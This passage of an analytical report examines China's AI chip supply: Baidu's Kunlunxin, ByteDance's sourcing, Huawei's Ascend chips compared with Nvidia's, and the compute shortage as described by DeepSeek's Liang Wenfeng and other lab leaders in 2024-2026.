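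The Information reported in September 2025 that Baidu was experimenting with training new versions of its main Ernie models on the P800, but had not given up Nvidia chips. In November 2025 Baidu announced two successors to the P800: the M100 for inference, due in early 2026, and the M300 for training and inference, due in early 2027.

Kunlunxin filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in January 2026, so the application gave the public no sales figures. In June, The Information reported that the company was targeting a $50 billion valuation and would require investors to buy chips worth three to seven times as much as the shares they wanted, according to The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026). An investor applying for $10 million of shares would also have to order $30 million to $70 million of chips. Reuters could not immediately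 verify the report. If the report is true, Kunlunxin's orders will overstate how much customers want the chips themselves.

Some other companies do seem to want its chips. Tencent already buys them and ByteDance was considering them, according to the same report as relayed by the Thai news site RYT9.

### ByteDance

ByteDance is a private company and discloses little, so most of what is known about its chips comes from unnamed sources. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned capital spending of 160 billion yuan for 2026, including 85 billion for AI processors. *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?* (Liu, June 2026) described the company's spending as still growing.

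ByteDance has found it increasingly hard to spend this money on Nvidia chips. In November 2025 The Information reported that Chinese regulators had barred the company from using them in new data centers in China. It could still rent them abroad until the US tightened its own rules a year later.

One remaining option is the RTX Pro 5500, an Nvidia graphics card for desktop workstations that complies with current US export rules. In early tests, ByteDance and others found that they could train smaller models by connecting large numbers of these cards, according to Radar Digital's summary of a report by The Information. The cards are slower than data center chips and have less memory. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than 10 million at about $11,000 each. That would come to $110 billion, about 26 times what Tencent had planned to spend on Nvidia chips in 2027, so many of the orders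 are probably speculative or duplicated. Nvidia plans to make only 6 million cards over two years.

ByteDance has long bought Chinese chips from Huawei and the Beijing designer Cambricon. In June 2026 it was negotiating with Iluvatar CoreX of Shanghai, which would become its third large domestic supplier, according to Reuters sources cited in ServerNews' *ByteDance ведёт переговоры о покупке китайских ИИ-ускорителей Iluvatar CoreX и Baidu* (2026). Chen (2026), in *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*, puts the planned order at 50,000 chips or more, all for inference. There is much less public evidence of ByteDance training models on domestic chips than of Alibaba or Baidu doing so.

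ByteDance is also designing a chip. *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the American chip company Qualcomm was helping ByteDance secure manufacturing capacity in July 2026. The Chinese newspaper *21st Century Business Herald* has published industry estimates that ByteDance's own chips could meet nearly half of its demand in 2027. This seems optimistic, since ByteDance was still looking for manufacturing capacity in mid-2026.

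### Designing a chip or buying one

A company that designs its own chip can fit it to its models, and its engineers can work directly with the chip's designers, as Huawei's Pangu Team could. It also avoids paying a supplier's profit margin, but has to pay for the design up front. If a design cost $500 million and each chip saved $5,000, the company would need 100,000 chips to break even. Selling to outsiders, as T-Head and Kunlunxin do, helps by spreading the design cost over more chips, though rivals may hesitate to depend on a competitor for computing power.

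A company that buys chips avoids this risk and can switch suppliers if one falls behind. But each additional type of chip comes with its own software. This is manageable for inference, because ByteDance could run one model on Huawei's chips and another on Iluvatar's without connecting them. Training on each new type, however, means repeating the kind of work Ant described.

Tencent, which is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, mainly buys its domestic chips from Huawei, while Alibaba and ByteDance want to put more into their own designs. Limited domestic manufacturing could hold back all three, whether they buy chips or design their own, according to the Reuters report summarized in TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026).

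A company that designs its own chip does so partly to get its own share of limited factory capacity. Suppose Chinese factories can make one million advanced AI chips a year and buyers want two million. If 200,000 of the chips made are ByteDance's own design, the factories make 200,000 fewer for Huawei, Cambricon and others. ByteDance is better off, but China as a whole gains computing power only if ByteDance's chips can do more computation than the ones they displace.

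Foreign factories, most obviously those of TSMC and Samsung, could add to the total, but US restrictions already limit Chinese designers' access to their most advanced production, and Washington could tighten those restrictions further. If it did, a company that had designed a chip for a foreign factory would lose its supply and have to adapt the design for a Chinese factory, where Huawei and other domestic designers are already competing for capacity.

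## What lab leaders have said about computing power

Most heads of Chinese AI labs agree that they are short of computing power, but they disagree about how much the shortage holds them back and how long it will last. Many of them made these statements to investors or customers, or had chips to sell.

### Liang Wenfeng in 2024

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave an interview to the Chinese business outlet Waves in July 2024, two months after the company's V2 model set off a price war. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise money, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The hedge fund High-Flyer was DeepSeek's only funder at the time, so Liang had no outside investors to please and little obvious reason to exaggerate.

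Liang also estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed one doubling to weaker model designs and training methods, and another to less efficient use of data. By this estimate, a Chinese lab with the same chips as an American one would still have been behind. Liang thought many developers of Chinese chips struggled because they had no technical community around them and worked from second-hand information.

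### The leaked investor meeting

In May 2026, reportedly on the 20th, Liang spoke online for about four hours to investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. A transcript spread on Chinese social media in July. DeepSeek did not confirm that it was genuine, according to Feng (2026) in the *South China Morning Post*, although investors reportedly did.

The Chinese transcript reads like uncorrected speech-recognition output. It mentions a "V3.2 Flash", probably meaning V4-Flash, and in the passage about the largest training runs the American company's name appears only as "AI". Some of the numbers could be wrong in the same way. But the meeting certainly took place. In June, before the leak, a source described it to the South China Morning Post, including Liang's repeated commitment to artificial general intelligence. In the transcript, the host also asks investors not to pass on sensitive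 figures such as the number of chips.

Liang had a reason to stress the shortage, since DeepSeek was raising money to buy chips. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that the round raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself. However, Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* that DeepSeek had already chosen most of the investors by the time of the meeting. Liang therefore probably did not need to win many of them over.

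### How large the shortage was

According to the transcript, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800. Most had arrived in the previous month or two, and nearly all the machines due in the following months were also Nvidia's. In 2024, ChinaTalk reported a guess by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 chips of this generation. If the transcript is right, that guess was much too high.

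Liang said the largest American models had about 800 billion active parameters, compared with tens of billions in China. American labs do not publish these numbers, so his figure for them is an estimate. Training a model of that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, not counting chips for research.

The Nvidia figure is plausible. In the Beam run, Reflection's B300 chips, which are closely related to the GB300, each did about 470 teraflops of useful work. At that speed, 50,000 chips could train an 800-billion-parameter model in about three and a half months on 45 trillion tokens, the number DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash.

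Huawei had offered DeepSeek only about 16,000 Ascend 950s, or 8% of the 200,000. Liang counted four of them as one Nvidia chip, so by his count the offer was equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips.

*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) argues that the four-to-one ratio is reasonable for inference but too generous to Huawei for training. It estimates that a GB300 delivers about three times the inference throughput of an Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 closest to the GB300 in memory, but eight to ten times as much in large training runs. Huawei's chips are closer to Nvidia's in memory speed, which often limits inference, than in arithmetic speed, which matters more for training.

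The table shows how long 16,000 Ascend 950s would need to train on 45 trillion tokens, calculated from the six-operations rule, the Beam run's speed and each of these ratios.

| Active parameters | Comparable model | Days at four to one | Days at eight to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | DeepSeek's current scale | 83 | 166 |
| 150 billion | DeepSeek's planned next step | 249 | 499 |
| 800 billion | Largest US models, by Liang's estimate | 1,330 | 2,660 |

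Training in 8-bit formats could shorten all of these times. Still, they are consistent with Liang's remark that 16,000 chips would be enough to train DeepSeek's current generation of models but not the next one. Liang hoped to start training a model with 150 billion active parameters at the end of 2026 at the earliest.

Liang said the Huawei chips did not amount to much, which understates their value a little. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that an Ascend 950 has roughly half the performance of an H100. By that estimate, the 16,000 chips would have added 40% to DeepSeek's existing computing power. Cunningham thinks this many chips could plausibly handle all of DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training.

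Liang also said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model on the largest American scale even if it spent all 50 billion yuan. That sum is 1 million yuan (about $148,000) for each of the 50,000 GB300s, well above their usual price. But DeepSeek would also need computing power for research and for running the finished model, and would have to pay extra for chips it could not easily buy. Liang thought spending even 20 billion yuan on chips in 2026 would be an excellent result for the purchasing department. Two years after the Waves interview, DeepSeek was raising money after all, but chips were still harder to get than funding.

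In a remark that was probably not meant for the public, Liang said the big internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", as ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* translates it. DeepSeek was buying from Huawei mainly to help Huawei build its software ecosystem. If the transcript is accurate here, it lends some support to the reports that DeepSeek had used banned Nvidia chips.

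### Huawei as a replacement for Nvidia

Liang was much more positive about Huawei's technology than about its supply. According to the transcript, Liang said the Ascend 950 supernode could do everything a GB200 or GB300 system could, with the same latency. It would need four times as many chips and arrive two years later, and would cost perhaps 50% to 100% more, which Liang considered acceptable.

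Liang expected the software problem to be solved within a year, for three reasons:

- AI can now write much of the code that a new chip needs.
- DeepSeek's engineers can write kernels in TileLang and adapt its compiler to Huawei's chips. Liang put the loss of speed at only 1% to 2%.
- New AI chips no longer have to share a design with graphics cards for games, as Nvidia's did, so CUDA matters less to them.

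This is a big change from Liang's view of domestic chips in 2024. Investors also found this part the hardest to believe. Training on domestic chips drew more questions than any other subject, according to ChinaTalk.

The claim of a two-year gap looks optimistic. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Nvidia's H100 began shipping in 2022, and four years later Huawei's Ascend 950 has half its performance.

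Huawei's chips also have a shorter useful life. Liang would write off an Nvidia chip over five years but a Huawei chip over three at most, because the Ascend 950 would soon use too much electricity for the work it did. For a system that costs 100 million yuan:

1. Over five years, the cost is 20 million yuan a year.
2. Over three years, it is 33.3 million, or two thirds more.
3. If the Huawei system also costs twice as much, it is 66.7 million, more than three times the Nvidia figure.

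Even so, buying Huawei's chips can make sense. Liang said DeepSeek set its prices so that a server paid for itself in ten months. At that rate, an Nvidia server would bring in six times its price over five years. A Huawei server that did the same work at twice the price would take 20 months to pay for itself and would bring in 1.8 times its price over three years. Electricity and other running costs would come out of that, but should still leave a profit.

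Getting enough Huawei chips was the harder problem. Liang said Huawei's limited output ruled out training a much larger model on its chips in 2026, though it might become possible in 2027 or 2028. He expected the shortage to last through 2028 but not for another five years. Epoch AI's figures support the first part of that forecast. The group estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because Huawei cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted next to the processor.

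Liang also blamed the way China divides its chips among companies. In the translation by The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works, Liang said that perhaps three American companies build foundation models, while far too many Chinese companies do the same work with fewer resources each. Liang expected three or four to remain.

### How far behind, and what followed the leak

News reports disagree on how far behind the US Liang thought China was. Zhang gives 12 to 18 months, while *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) gives six to 18. The reports differ because, according to the transcript, Liang gave several figures in a single answer: 12 months, 12 to 18, six to 12, two years, and finally one to two years. Elsewhere, Liang said that Chinese models might be able to replace foreign ones that same year.

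In the same answer, Liang claimed that DeepSeek had achieved comparable results with a twentieth of the computing power used in the US. This can be compatible with the 2024 estimate that Chinese labs needed four times as much, because a lab that arrives a year or two later can use methods that others have already worked out. Liang acknowledged this advantage and wanted to cut the delay to three to six months, while using a larger fraction of the American computing power.

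*DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that within days of the leak, DeepSeek told some prospective investors it was suspending its second funding round. The article's unnamed sources said Liang's frustration over the online reports was part of the reason. DeepSeek had been seeking at least 10 billion yuan at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan, and might still resume the deal.

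Later reports suggest that DeepSeek was becoming more serious about domestic chips. In the May meeting, Liang hoped DeepSeek would not have to design its own chips, but by July it was doing so, according to Sohail (2026), *DeepSeek Looks To Sidestep Huawei As It Begins In-House AI Chip Journey*. In September, Liang told investors that training more on domestic chips was a major priority and that Huawei could start delivering training chips in the fourth quarter, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. A month later, The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* reported that DeepSeek was also helping to design future Huawei chips.

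Huawei said in mid-September that it expected customers to use its systems widely for training in 2027. At the end of that month, DeepSeek released its Ascend tools and said that it and Huawei had also developed a supernode solution based on 128 Ascend 950 chips, according to *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). Public statements from both companies thus support the direction the anonymous sources describe, but not the delivery date.

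### The January 2026 meeting in Beijing

Other lab leaders had publicly described the shortage several months before the leak. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, spoke on January 10, 2026, at AGI-Next, a conference in Beijing linked to Tsinghua University. He said a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading US labs within three to five years.

Lin's main reason was that OpenAI could devote a huge amount of computing power to next-generation research, while Chinese labs used most of theirs to serve existing customers. Such a shortage hurts experiments most, since they bring in no money at first. Lin's remark carries some weight because Alibaba was one of the best-supplied companies in China, with its own chips as well as Nvidia's, and had nothing obvious to gain from such a low estimate.

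Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu and a professor at Tsinghua, warned that the gap with the US might be widening. He said Chinese labs' open models had created the impression that the labs were catching up, but American labs kept many of their models closed. Tang gave this warning even though Zhipu had listed its shares in Hong Kong only two days earlier.

Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, was more optimistic than Lin about a Chinese company taking the lead, but he said this depended partly on whether China could overcome its bottleneck in chip manufacturing, including lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Tencent mostly buys its chips, so it depends on other companies to solve that problem.

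### Labs that say they use only domestic chips

Days after the conference, Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator. The company said it had trained the model from start to finish on Huawei's Ascend servers, using Huawei's MindSpore framework. One part of the model, with 9 billion parameters, plans the image as a sequence of tokens, and a second part, with 7 billion, turns the plan into a detailed picture.

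GLM-Image shows that a company other than Huawei could take a modern image model through every stage of training on Ascend chips. But the model is far smaller than Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, and its larger part started from an existing Zhipu language model. It therefore provides little evidence about pre-training a leading language model on Ascend. Zhipu also had more reason than most companies to try the chips, since the US had put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in January 2025.

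The speech-technology company iFlytek has been on the same list since 2019. Its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, has said that the company trained its Spark X1 reasoning model entirely on Chinese chips, and that this takes extra time because engineers must first adapt the software. His statement about the extra time is more convincing than his claim about the chips, because iFlytek sells to schools and public bodies, and using Chinese technology helps it win their business.

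Meituan, best known for food delivery, has made the largest claim. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. About 48 billion of the parameters are active on average, and Meituan used more than 35 trillion tokens, so training took about 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Meituan said its chips had less memory than an H800, so Cunningham infers that they were probably Huawei's older Ascend 910B or something similar.

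Cunningham estimates that the run took about 33 days and finds Meituan's account technically plausible. Meituan says it never had to roll the run back to an earlier state, but it did not publish the failure rate, the MFU or the actual duration. If the account is right, domestic chips can already pre-train a model at what Liang called the current Chinese scale, provided the lab can get enough of them. DeepSeek's 16,000 newer chips would make a much smaller cluster.

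### Surplus or shortage

On November 14, 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told a group from the International Collegiate Programming Contest that the world would have too much computing power, not too little, according to Caixin Global (2025). The group included contest officials, coaches and medal winners, and Ren told them he was a layman in their field, according to Huawei's minutes. Huawei released the remarks three weeks later.

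Huawei could not meet demand, and talk of a coming surplus makes that look less serious, although a chipmaker would normally benefit if customers feared a shortage. Ren may be right in the long run, since Liang also expects supply to improve within five years. But Ren's prediction does not fit 2026, when Huawei could offer one of its most important partners only 16,000 chips. Dong Longfei, a senior vice-president of the rival chipmaker Moore Threads, said in July 2026 that "computing power is in short supply", according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). Dong had chips to sell too, but the labs also describe a shortage.

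Moonshot gave the most concrete recent warning, saying that its major releases would slow down without overseas computing. The company had good reason to oppose the new US rule, but the warning was also a poor message for investors. Moonshot had raised $3.5 billion that summer and was already discussing another round before a stock market listing.

Cunningham's estimates for Kimi K3, Moonshot's model with 104 billion active parameters, make the warning believable. A cluster of 50,000 GB300s could theoretically pre-train K3 in about five days, while the same number of Ascend 950DTs would need about 49. The final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing power used to develop a model. Most of the rest goes on experiments and smaller training runs, which would also take much longer on slower chips.
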